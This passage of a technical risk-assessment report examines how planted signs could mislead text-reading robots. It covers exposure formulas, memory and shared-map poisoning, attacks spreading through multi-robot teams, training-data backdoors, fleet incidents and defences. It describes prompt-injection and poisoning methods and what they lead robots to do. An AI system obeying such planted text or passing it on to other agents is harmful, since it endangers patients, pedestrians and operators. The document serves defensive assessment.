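No public scheme appears to pool reports of unexplained stops by different companies' robots at the same place. The card industry has had a similar scheme for years. FICO's *The State of Card Skimming in the US* (2026) describes a notification service that sent more than 3,200 reports of compromised locations in 2025, when skimming affected more than 3,500 financial institutions. A bank alerted to a compromised cash machine can protect its customers even if it has seen only one suspicious payment itself.

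In robotics, the companies that would benefit most from sharing stop counts may have little data to contribute. In the earlier example of a lift with 92 passes a day, one company's cleaning robot makes two of them. If a sign stopped 40% of passes, that company would need almost four days to reach its third stop alone, but about two hours with the pooled count. The delivery company, which makes the other 90 passes, would need two hours either way. It has little reason of its own to share, so the hospital may have to ask it to.

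American efforts to share information about AI threats are broader and less far along. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, published a playbook with voluntary procedures for reporting security incidents that involve AI systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). In February 2026, a senior CISA official described the effort as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

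A separate organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announces a body that monitors threats, including physical and cyber ones. A national centre could warn robot makers about a new type of sign, but to get a particular sign removed sooner, a report has to reach the other companies in the same corridor within hours.

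Hospitals have their own information-sharing body, Health-ISAC, but legal worries can limit what companies will discuss. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* covers ANCHOR-CI, a new federal council for operators of critical infrastructure. The council's founding notice omits the liability protections that participants had under the previous council. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said companies had relied on those protections to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

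For sidewalks, Washington, D.C., comes closest to having a central record. The D.C. Code's *§ 50–110.04. Reporting requirements* (November 2024 version) requires delivery robot operators to report any hacking of their robots' systems to the city, including where it happened. It also bars the city's transport department from disclosing these records to third parties. The department could therefore notice that two companies had trouble on the same corner, but could not pass one company's records to the other. It is unclear whether a robot that obeys a paper sign counts as hacked, since nobody has broken into its systems.

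Other places are still developing their rules. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps in how cities govern sidewalk robots. KIRO 7 reports that representatives of several cities have been meeting to discuss such policies, with data sharing a major topic. It also reports that robot companies have been more willing to provide data than self-driving car companies.

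Public incident databases record events much more serious than a few strange stops. One entry, the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), covers a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, damaged property and blocked sidewalks. A local count of stops might locate a planted sign long before it caused an incident of that kind.

Operators could send each other short reports giving only the place, the time, the robot's model and the type of failure. Those details are enough for a pooled count and reveal nothing about patients, customers or cargo. In Christchurch, the fake stickers were on machines belonging to the council and other parking providers. The council worked with those providers and the police to get the stickers recognised and removed, without needing a national centre.

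### How long the stand-ins lasted

The Kelowna case is unusual because the times when the stickers went up and came down are both known. City cameras filmed three people applying them at about 7 p.m. on 11 February 2026. According to Global News' *RCMP investigating after fraudulent QR codes found on 75 Kelowna parking meters* (2026), city staff reported the stickers the next day, and crews removed all 75 within hours. The stickers were probably up for less than about 30 hours, including a night, when few people park. A robot fleet working around the clock would have passed them many more times in the same period.

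Other cities' reports usually leave out how long the stickers had been up. Mississauga says how fast its staff responded but not when the stickers appeared. In Orlando, the authorities had not confirmed how long the scam had been running, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando parking meter scam*. Cities may also be more likely to announce a sticker they caught quickly than one that went unnoticed for months, so one day is an optimistic figure.

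Skimmers lasted longer. FICO (2016) reports that compromises of American cash machines lasted an average of 36 days in 2014 and 14 days in 2015, and FICO (2017) gives 11 days for 2016. The figures are old, and FICO's more recent review gives no durations. FICO attributed the fall in 2015 to criminals moving faster, not to better inspections. A thief has to come back for a skimmer or its data, which may end the attack early. Someone who leaves a paper sign has no need to return, so the attack continues until another person removes it.

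The latest figures for computer networks come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false pretences. The affected organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations and learned of the intrusion from outside in the rest.

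Fourteen days may be too high an estimate for a staffed building, because a sign has to be visible to work, while an intruder in a network tries to hide. But security teams have software that looks for intruders all day, and few buildings have anything similar for notices. The figure is also a median, and the exposure formula requires an average. If nine signs each stay for one day and a tenth stays for 90, the median is one day but the average is almost ten.

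Old records also help establish when a sign went up. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so investigators could not tell how or when the intrusions began. A robot operator that deletes camera images after a month would have the same difficulty with a sign that had been up for two months.

Until better data is available, one day and 14 days are reasonable low and high figures for a first estimate. One day suits a place where staff check the space daily and know what belongs there. Fourteen days is more realistic for a sidewalk or a corridor that nobody in particular looks after, and even that may be too short if no one is responsible for removing notices.

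### Measuring the delay in a building

A building manager can replace these stand-ins with measurements by putting up a few harmless notices that clearly don't belong, at different times and places, and recording how long each one stays. The notices should not contain requests or instructions for people or robots.

It is important to count the notices that nobody finds. Suppose the manager puts up ten and stops the test after 14 days. Staff have removed six of them, after a total of nine days on the wall, and four are still there. The six lasted 1.5 days on average, but that ignores the ones that did best at escaping notice. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a better estimate is the total time that all ten were up divided by the number of removals:

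**(9 + 4 × 14) / 6 = about 11 days.**

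## Checking whether the effect outlasts the visit

Taking down a planted sign ends the attack only if no robot has stored false information from it. A robot that only stopped in front of the sign works normally once it has driven on. But if it recorded the corridor as closed, it will still avoid the corridor the next day, and so may every robot that uses the same record. This is similar to a computer picking up malware from a compromised website, except that a virus scanner wouldn't find the false record.

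The false information can travel by four routes:

| Route | What the system must do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own memory | Save what the camera or model reported and use it later | Simulation, within a single job |
| A map shared by the fleet | Let one robot's observation change the map that others use | Argument only |
| Messages to other robots | Pass one robot's report to the model that controls another | Simulation, without a real sign |
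| Logs used for training | Train new models on trips that include affected passes | Argument only |

Nobody appears to have demonstrated any of these routes with a planted sign and a physical robot.

### What a robot remembers

According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), a stored error does harm only if the software saves something derived from the attacker's text, retrieves it during a later job and acts on it. Suppose a robot saves a false note after half of its affected passes, retrieves that note on 40% of later jobs and acts on it half of those times. One affected pass then spoils an average of 10% of later jobs. Published success rates may cover only part of this chain, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating a rate measured on notes already in memory as the rate for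 the whole attack.

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports the closest test on a robot, using a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it. The robot kept a 3D map that divided the home into 5 cm cubes and recorded what was in each. When a sticker with a misleading label made the vision model misidentify something, the software saved the error in the map and never checked it again. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials (68%). In several trials it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back for it, because the map still listed the sticker as the target.

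The researchers had added a text-sensitive vision model to a robot program that otherwise ignored writing. They also chose the 59 trials from a set of 1,199 because, in most of the others, the robot failed too early even without a sticker for the attack's effect to show. Each map lasted only until the end of its trial, so the experiment shows an error lasting for seconds after the sign is out of view but doesn't test whether one could last for days.

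Longer-lasting effects have appeared in software agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on a computer. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), attacks on the memory of two such agents succeeded 50% of the time on average. The attacks worked better when an agent read and wrote its memory more freely. The survey of memory security describes an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned, but that attacker could write to the store directly, which someone who leaves a sign can't do.

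The evidence for robots is thin. Only two of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues collected target a robot's memory or other background text. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) argues that a poisoned memory could make a robot repeat the same unsafe act.

One experiment on a physical robot shows an outdated memory influencing its decisions, although there was no attacker. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) had a Spot robot look for a red stool they had removed. One version of the software deleted its record of each failed search when the job ended. From all three starting points, it chose the stool's old location as its next destination. A version that kept the record chose somewhere else each time. An operator drove the robot to distant destinations, so the experiment tested only how Spot chose destinations. A false memory created by a sign would probably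 affect those choices in the same way, but the experiment didn't measure how often a sign would create one.

### A false closure in a shared map

If robots share a map and one finds a corridor blocked, the others can save time by planning around it. A false closure would spread the same way. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) argues more generally that a poisoned entry in a robot's stored knowledge could give it a false object location or safety rule.

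Suppose ten delivery robots share a map and together use a hospital corridor 60 times a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. At 9 a.m., a planted sign causes one of them to mark the corridor as closed. A porter throws the sign away at noon, but nobody corrects the map for five days. The number of rerouted trips is

**trips per day that need the corridor × days until someone corrects the map = 60 × 5 = 300.**

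The exposure formula counts only one affected pass. The other nine robots may never have seen the sign, and nearly all of the 300 trips take place after it has been removed. If each detour takes two minutes, the fleet loses ten hours of driving time. If the corridor is the only way to a ward, deliveries to that ward fail instead.

The closure also makes its cause harder to detect. Robots stop using the corridor and no longer pass the sign, so an alarm that requires three unexplained stops will register at most one. They also collect no evidence that the corridor is open. An assessor should therefore report rerouted trips separately from affected passes, because a low count of affected passes could mean that robots are avoiding the corridor because the map marks it as closed.

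Robots needn't write to the map often for this to matter. Suppose a sign affects 24 passes before someone removes it, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a false closure. The chance of at least one closure is

**1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%.**

### What robots pass on to each other

A robot can also repeat what it read to other robots, or a central model can use one robot's observations when it directs the rest. *When Prompts Control Robots*, published in August 2026, includes tests of the second arrangement in a simulated kitchen. Most of the study's 252 runs involved a single robot, but in the others GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, controlled two or three. The researchers simulated the reading of a sign by adding the attacker's text to a robot's observations. In some of the runs with several robots, they added it for only one and counted how often the others carried out at least one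 of the attacker's actions:

| Robots in the team | Robot whose observations contained the text | Runs in which each teammate was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Two | First | 100% |
| Two | Second | 0% |
| Three | First | 60% |
| Three | Third | 0% |

Each row covers only five runs. The pattern follows from the design, because a single request to the model contained every robot's observations and returned an action for each robot in a fixed order. The attacker's text influenced only robots that came later in that order.

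When the first of two robots encountered the text, the model assigned most of the attacker's work to the second. An investigator who inspected only the robot that misbehaved would be inspecting one that never encountered the text. Checking whether the team finished its job wouldn't have helped much either, because in 13 of the 30 runs in this part of the study, the robots completed both their own task and the attacker's.

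The researchers then gave each robot a separate request to the model. In a new comparison with two robots, the teammate was affected in three of five runs with the shared request and in none of five with separate ones. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the two designs were equally risky, all three affected runs would still fall in the shared group one time in twelve. But separate requests also protected both teammates in five runs with three robots.

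The robots still shared a text memory, and a specially written message entered it in all five runs. The message appeared in the teammate's stated reasoning in four runs but led to an action in only one, after the teammate had finished its own work. Each run ended after at most 30 steps, so the study doesn't show whether the memory would have affected the next day's jobs.

In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (May 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues gave each robot its own model and let the robots exchange messages. An attacker spoke to one robot rather than using a sign. The scenarios were a warehouse patrol, a hospital and an escort for hazardous cargo. The paper describes an interface to real robots, but according to its ethics statement, all the experiments took place in simulation.

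Of the 832 unsafe events the researchers recorded, the first robot triggered 38.5% directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered 61.5%. In the fastest case, the attack compromised the whole team in an average of three rounds of communication. The researchers also scored how far the attack spread, with results from 0.52 to 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 1. The scores give more weight to indirect spread, so they are not the share of robots affected.

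The attacker could build trust with the first robot over several messages, which a paper sign can't do because it can't respond. The study can therefore suggest what might happen after a robot accepts a false instruction, but it provides little evidence of how often a sign would get a robot to accept one.

Its results also show why testing robots one at a time isn't enough. Robots running GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, had a perfect score for resisting harmful commands, yet the attack still scored 0.62 for spread among them. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) make the same point about AI agents in general, which can form an unsafe system even when each agent is safe individually.

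According to *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026), a robot may refuse an unsafe request but accept the same aim when another robot presents it as a progress report or a warning. With planted signs, verifying the sender wouldn't solve this problem, because the report does come from a trusted robot. The receiving robot has to check the claim, for example against its own sensors.

### Training on affected trips

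If a company trains new models on its robots' logs, an error caused by a sign could recur in places where the sign never hung. This could happen only if the logs included the robot's pass by the sign and the company treated the robot's response as an example to copy. Removing failed trips from the data would help, but a robot that delivers to the wrong ward may record the trip as a success.

A single sign would probably have little influence on a large dataset. If it affects 80 trips in a day and the company trains on 100,000 trips, the affected trips make up 0.08% of the data. The share would be larger if the company trained a separate model for each building, or if the sign stayed up for weeks.

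Liu and colleagues describe several studies of attacks that plant harmful behaviour in robot models through their training data, including one on effects that persist through further training. The affected models can still do well on ordinary tasks, so a good test score doesn't rule out the problem. But the attackers in these studies prepared the training data deliberately, and no study seems to have traced what a robot's camera records of a sign through ordinary logs and into a new model.

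### What to ask and test

An assessor should first find out what the robot records, where, and whether text captured by its camera can change those records. A simple test is to put up a notice stating some unimportant fact, drive the robot past it on an ordinary trip, and take the notice down. The operator then searches the memory, map and message logs for the fact, including paraphrases, because the software may have summarised the wording. If the fact is there, the operator can restart the robot and give it a job in which the fact would matter. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, similarly exposes an agent to poisoned material and tracks the effect on later tasks.

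Next, the assessor needs to know who else reads the entry. The assessor can detect some sharing within the building by giving the same job to a second robot that never passed the notice. The supplier has to say whether the data also reach other sites or its training team. The answer determines which robots someone must check after an incident. These may include robots that the exposure formula left out because they can't read signs. For example, a robot with no camera will still take a detour if its map marks a corridor as closed.

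The third question is when entries expire. In the false closure example, a four-hour limit would have cut the rerouted trips from 300 to about ten. The limit works there because the porter removed the sign before the entry expired. If a sign is still up when its entry expires, the next robot to pass can renew the closure. A short limit also deletes genuine closures, so the operator may want staff to confirm those that need to last longer.

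Some systems instead delete an entry when robots repeatedly fail to confirm it. Shrote and colleagues tested this on eight entries for objects that were still there and eight for objects they had removed. Deleting an entry after one to three failed checks eliminated all eight outdated ones, but also five of the eight correct ones. Waiting for six failures still eliminated three correct ones. For some views of a blue chair's location, the model found no chair in six out of six checks, whether or not the chair was there.

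Repeated checks from almost the same position gave the same result 90% of the time, so they added little information. A rule that requires two robots to confirm a closure has the same problem if both run the same model and read the same sign, because the second report is hardly independent of the first.

Finally, the assessor should ask whether the operator can undo an entry and everything derived from it. Undoing it requires a record of which robot made the entry, when, where and from which image, so that the operator can find every entry made near the sign while it was up. Without that record, the only safe option may be to restore an older copy of the whole map, which also discards genuine changes. If nobody knows when the sign went up, the operator won't know how old that copy has to be.

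Deleting the original entry may not be enough. Liu and colleagues point out that automatic summaries can preserve a malicious entry in condensed form, and other robots may have their own copies. A model trained on the data is even harder to correct, because there is no single entry to delete. The company would have to return to an earlier version or retrain the model without data from the affected trips.

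The operator can test the rollback by adding a harmless false entry to the map, such as a closure in a corridor that no robot needs, and asking staff to remove it from every robot and backup. The number of days to use when estimating rerouted trips is the time staff take to remove the entry plus the time it would normally take someone to notice the error.

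## Working out the exposure of a warehouse, a hospital corridor and a sidewalk

An assessor who has estimates for traffic, legibility, compliance and time in place can combine them into one figure for each site. For robot model 1, let *n*₁ be the number of passes per day, *r*₁ the reading share and *c*₁ the compliance rate, and so on for the other models. If the sign stays up for *T* days, the expected number of affected passes is

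**E = T × (n₁r₁c₁ + n₂r₂c₂ + …).**

*E* is the number to expect if somebody puts up one sign. It doesn't account for how likely that is, or for the detours that a false map entry can cause after the sign is taken down.

### Three invented sites

Every input in this table is assumed. An assessor at a real site would count passes from logs or a tally, measure the reading share and compliance rate in tests with harmless notices, and time how long such notices last to estimate the days in place.

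| | Warehouse | Hospital corridor | Sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per day (assumed) | 5,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Share of passes by robots that read text (assumed) | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Days in place (assumed) | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Reading share of those robots (assumed) | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Compliance rate (assumed) | 70% | 90% for two thirds of passes, 30% for the rest | 50% |
| **Affected passes** | **35** | **42** | **63** |

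In the warehouse, 4,900 of the daily passes are by robots that follow floor markers, so they add nothing. The other 100 give

1 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35.

The hospital needs a term for each of its two models:

2 × (40 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 2 × (18 + 3) = 42.

The second model makes a third of the passes but only a seventh of the affected ones. An assessor who had tested only that model and applied its 30% rate to the whole corridor would have estimated 18 affected passes.

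For the sidewalk, the calculation is

14 × 30 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 63.

### Why the quietest place comes out highest

On an average day, the sign affects 35 passes in the warehouse, 21 in the hospital and 4.5 on the sidewalk. The sidewalk has the highest total only because the sign stays up there for two weeks. Its total passes the warehouse's on the eighth day and the hospital's on the tenth. If a shopkeeper threw the sign away after one day, the sidewalk would have by far the lowest total.

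The warehouse's total is low for a different reason, the kind of robots it uses, and that could change. If the operator replaced them all with models that read text and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 35 to 1,750. The ranking of the three sites therefore holds only for the robots that use them now.

### Changing one input at a time

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10% error in any of them changes the result by 10%, unless that input applies to only one of several models. Some inputs are likely to be further off than others. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their assumed values. The ranges for days in place and compliance are the low and high figures from the stand-ins and published tests discussed earlier. The other two ranges are guesses.

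| Input changed | Range | Warehouse (35) | Hospital corridor (42) | Sidewalk (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per day | 20% fewer to 20% more | 28 to 42 | 34 to 50 | 50 to 76 |
| Reading share | 20% to 80% | 14 to 56 | 17 to 67 | 42 to 168 |
| Days in place | 1 to 14 | 35 to 490 | 21 to 294 | 4.5 to 63 |
| Compliance rate, all models | 5% to 98% | 2.5 to 49 | 3 to 59 | 6 to 123 |

Finding out who removes stray notices, or testing whether the robots obey signs at all, would narrow the estimate far more than a second day of counting robots, because the robot count is already the least uncertain input. For the warehouse, the 2% is also worth checking, since at 10% the total would be 175.

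The ranges in the table understate the overall uncertainty because several inputs can be wrong in the same direction. The hospital total is about 0.5 with all four inputs at their lowest values and about 790 with all four at their highest. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate of 42 is rough.

### The hospital corridor with an alarm

Suppose the fleet software raises an alarm at the third unexplained stop in the corridor. The sign affects 42 of 120 passes, or 35%. If every affected robot visibly stops, the third stop comes after an average of

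**3 / 0.35 = 8.6 passes,**

which takes about three and a half hours at 60 passes a day. If it then takes two hours to remove the sign, five more robots pass and the sign affects 1.75 of them on average. The total is about five affected passes instead of 42.

The result depends on how many of the failures anyone can see. If half of the affected robots stop and the other half drive smoothly to the wrong ward, the alarm goes off after six affected passes on average. If only a fifth of them stop, it takes 15 affected passes and about 17 hours. Once the visible share falls below about 7%, the third stop would on average come after the two days are up, so the alarm would usually be too late to help. (These figures ignore stops with other causes and assume that the software keeps counting until the third stop, however long that takes.)

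### From affected passes to harm

In an affected pass, a medicine cart may wait two minutes, a robot may block a fire route, or a robot may collide with a patient. If an assessor counts all affected passes equally, 42 short delays look worse than one serious injury.

A power cut in San Francisco shows how unevenly harm can be spread. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out about 30% of the city, including many traffic lights. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a taxi by hand. At least three taxis directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

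According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". That is consistent with the city's figures of three cars out of 1,500, or 0.2%, though those three may have done more harm than all the others combined.

If the assessor combines different types of harm by giving each a weight, the total depends heavily on the weights chosen. Suppose that one in 500 affected passes in the hospital corridor blocks an emergency, a rate borrowed from the power cut for illustration. The 42 affected passes would then include an average of 0.084 such cases. If a blocked emergency counts as 100 times as bad as a stopped cart, these cases add about 8 units to the 42 for ordinary stops. If it counts as 1,000 times as bad, they add 84 and make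 up most of the total. The weight is a moral and practical judgement, so the assessor should state it or report the harms on separate lines.

The lines also need different units, with delays measured in minutes lost and a fire route in how long it stays blocked. If each of the 42 affected robots blocks the corridor for ten minutes, the corridor is blocked for up to seven of the 48 hours, so there is up to a 15% chance that it is blocked when an emergency starts at a random moment. One robot stuck there overnight for ten hours would block it for longer, although it counts as a single affected pass.

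How long a robot blocks the way depends partly on how quickly someone can reach its operator. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the power cut. In at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

Collisions are rarer, and the damage depends on what the robot hits. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes two crashes within a week, one by a Serve robot and one by a robot from Coco, another sidewalk delivery company. Coco said its crash was the first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries, and that its robots travel at only about 5 mph. The crash still left broken glass on a public sidewalk. Nothing suggests that a sign caused either crash, but a sign that sent a robot off course beside a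 glass wall could cause similar damage.

Accounting for harm may change the ranking of the three sites. In a fenced warehouse, most affected passes would probably cause delays. On a sidewalk, a stopped robot might block a wheelchair user or stand in a crossing. The hospital has fewer affected passes than the sidewalk, but its manager may have more reason to act if the corridor is a fire route.

### When the inputs depend on one another

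A calculation based on averages can go wrong if the robots that read best also obey most. The hospital example gave both models a reading share of 50%. Suppose instead that the more compliant model can read the sign on 65% of passes and the other on 20%. The average is still 50%, but the total is now

2 × (40 × 0.65 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 49.

Multiplying the average reading share by the average compliance rate would still give 42. The assessor can avoid this error by entering each model into the formula separately.

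Compliance and days in place also depend on each other, because a sign that stops many robots is more likely to be noticed. The hospital figure of 294 combines a 14-day stay with a sign that affects a third of all passes, but staff would probably have noticed so many stopped robots much sooner. A sign that misdirects one robot in 50 could realistically last 14 days, but it would affect only about 17 of the 840 passes.

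The failure rate can also rise as more robots are affected, as it did during the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed the replies. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped at first, but that the growing number of requests was overloading the system by evening.

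If each stalled car had failed at one dark signal, the failure rate would have been about 1,500 out of 8,500, or 18%. That rate would have been too high for the afternoon and too low for the evening. A hospital whose robots ask a remote operator for help could have the same problem. A sign that confuses the robots might cause little delay when one robot an hour asks for help, but a long queue when ten do.

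Affected robots can also stop unaffected ones. Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. The exposure formula includes only the robots that obeyed the sign, not those stuck behind them.

### When a few robots make most of the passes

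Suppose two robots make all 30 daily passes on the sidewalk. One passes 24 times a day and the other six times. Their cameras are mounted at different heights and they run different models, so each robot either obeys the sign on every pass or never does. To match the sidewalk example, each has a 15% chance of being vulnerable (30% × 50%), independently of the other. Over 14 days, the possible outcomes are:

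| Vulnerable robots | Chance | Affected passes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | 0 |
| Only the less busy one | 13% | 84 |
| Only the busy one | 13% | 336 |
| Both | 2% | 420 |

The average is still 63 affected passes, but the actual total can't be 63. It is usually zero, and when the busy robot is vulnerable it is more than five times the average. An assessor should therefore report how many robots make the passes and what share the busiest one makes. In this example, testing the busy robot alone would remove most of the uncertainty about the total.

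### Places that have affected a whole fleet

Several recorded events allow a rough check of this reasoning. In each, one place caused trouble for many vehicles from the same fleet, with no attacker involved.

In 2021, Waymo's cars, which still had human drivers on board, kept driving into a dead end on 15th Avenue in San Francisco, turning round and leaving. A resident said in CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street* that up to 50 came on some days, and a neighbour said it had gone on for six to eight weeks or more. Waymo, quoted in Government Technology's *Why are Waymo AVs flocking to one dead end in San Francisco?*, said that signs restricting traffic on a nearby street obliged the cars to turn round. The signs were genuine, so the cars were right to obey them.

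Fifty cars a day for six to eight weeks would be 2,100 to 2,800 passes, although only the worst days had 50. With the 14 days assumed for the sidewalk, the estimate would have been only 700. As in the invented example, modest daily traffic added up to a large total over a long stay. Residents noticed the pattern, but an alarm that counts stopped vehicles might never have gone off, because the cars turned round lawfully and drove on.

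In May 2026, a resident of a cul-de-sac in Atlanta told WSB-TV that about 50 empty Waymo cars had come through between six and seven one morning. When the station's crew visited around mid-morning, it saw only one, with a person in the driver's seat. A traffic count taken at only one of those times would have been badly wrong. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports that Waymo worked with its fleet partner on the routing but did not explain what had sent the cars there.

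Sidewalk robots have also clustered. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several Coco robots changed routes simultaneously as they left their station. A runner told World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, that she had seen at least 12 on 31 August (*它們要去哪？*). Those in the middle seemed to be trying to leave, while those at the ends hardly moved. Coco said it cleared the robots within minutes and corrected the route settings.

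FOX 11's *Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic* reports that dozens of Waymo cars also blocked a street in downtown Los Angeles, apparently while returning to their charging site. Both events support the advice to start a traffic count near stations and charging docks. They are weaker evidence about signs, because the vehicles' routing seems to have brought them together.

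In Culver City, near Los Angeles, Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck on one right turn over several days in March 2026. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* could not establish whether something at the intersection or a wider software fault caused the problem. An investigator looking for a planted sign would face the same uncertainty.

An operator can sometimes fix such a problem for its whole fleet at once, but the fix doesn't reach other companies' robots. ABC7 News reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that Waymo can now send instructions to its cars during a regional outage, so they no longer need to ask for help at dark traffic lights. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic. The recall required only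 a software update, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

Nearly all of these events involve Waymo, whose large fleet operates on public streets where residents can film it. Similar failures in warehouses and hospitals may go unreported. The events therefore show that one place can affect a whole fleet, but not how often this happens.

### Whether anyone has done it deliberately

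Outside research, no one appears to have documented a deliberate attack on robots that was tied to a location. News coverage of deceptive signs is mostly about experiments. For example, TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* covers the driving and drone tests by Burbano and colleagues. A local report or an operator's private records may still describe a case.

The closest case is from an Atlanta cul-de-sac, where a resident put a warning sign in the street to keep Waymo cars out. *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) describes the sign as a neon figure with a flag. The sign blocked the entrance, and at one point eight cars were stuck trying to turn round. The resident had left an object in a fixed place to change what every passing Waymo did, but didn't want the jam. The sign was also a physical obstacle that the cars were right not to drive through,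 so the case isn't evidence that they misread anything.

In San Francisco in October 2025, someone used traffic cones and a home-made sign to try to keep Waymo cars out of another dead end at night. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours*, which summarises a report by the news site SFGate, says up to seven cars an hour had been coming. Days later the sign was still there, and Waymo had stopped allowing pick-ups and drop-offs on the street. Nobody could tell whether the sign, the cones or a change of route was responsible. Much of the sign's text was an explanation and a request to human drivers, so this was a protest rather than an attempt to deceive a machine.

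Other deliberate disruptions affected only some vehicles. Fortune (2026) describes a prank in which 50 people ordered Waymo cars to one dead-end street at the same time, and the company disabled rides there until the next morning. The effect was tied to a place, but the attack went through the app, so it could reach only Waymo. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on them. The protesters had to approach each car, so the disruption was not tied to a place.

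The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Few working robots are known to act on text they happen to see, so until recently an attacker would have had little to gain. An attack could also go unrecorded because it looked like an ordinary fault.

It also means that there is no recorded frequency for converting *E* into a yearly figure, so an assessor who needs one has to assume how often a sign will appear. If a sign appears once in ten years in the fenced warehouse and once a year on the open sidewalk, the expected totals are 3.5 and 63 affected passes a year. For a single sign, the sidewalk's total was less than twice the warehouse's, but on these assumptions its expected yearly total is 18 times as high.

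## Reducing the exposure

Because the exposure formula multiplies its factors, several modest improvements can have a large combined effect. In the invented hospital corridor, one sign affects 42 passes. Halving the reading share, the compliance rate and the days in place would leave about five. The main measures, in the order of the quantities they lower, are:

| Quantity | Site manager | Fleet operator |
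|---|---|---|
| How often a sign appears | Control who may post notices, and where | |
| Passes per day | Offer robots a route that visitors can't use | Reroute the robots that obey most readily |
| Reading share | Keep notices away from places where robots wait | Turn or mask the camera |
| Compliance rate | Report temporary hazards through the fleet software | Treat seen text as information and check each action |
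| Days in place | Keep an inventory, inspect busy spots, name an owner for every wall | Report unfamiliar signs |
| Harm per affected pass | Keep a second route open | Limit what a sign can trigger, and ask a person |

### Fewer signs, passes and readable notices

Building managers can ban all notices on the walls around lifts and charging docks. Any notice there is then out of place, and a cleaner can remove it without judging what it says. This rule is harder to get around than one requiring an official stamp on every notice, because an attacker can copy a stamp. Genuine notices can go in a locked frame nearby, outside the robots' view. On a sidewalk, the robot operator has no such control and depends on the owners of walls and lamp posts.

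Rerouting helps most when it applies to the robots with the most affected passes. In the hospital example, the more compliant model accounts for 36 of the 42. Sending only that model through a staff corridor would leave six affected passes in the original corridor. The rerouted robots would still pass other walls, so this helps only if fewer people can reach those walls unnoticed.

A robot waiting for a lift can face the doors instead of a noticeboard, which has no drawback. The operator can also mask parts of the image before it reaches the planner, while leaving the obstacle sensors untouched. Masking the upper wall is reasonable for a robot that needs to see only doors, people and the floor, but it also hides any genuine warning posted there.

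*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* reports a test, on an image-editing program rather than a robot, of a filter that removes everything that looks like an instruction. The filter cut the success rate of misleading text to 0%, but the program also followed 0% of the genuine notices, which were copyright and do-not-edit warnings.

### Treating seen text as information

A less drastic approach lets the robot read a sign without treating it as an order. The same researchers divided the work into three steps, each with its own call to the model:

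1. The first call lists any text and symbols in the image.
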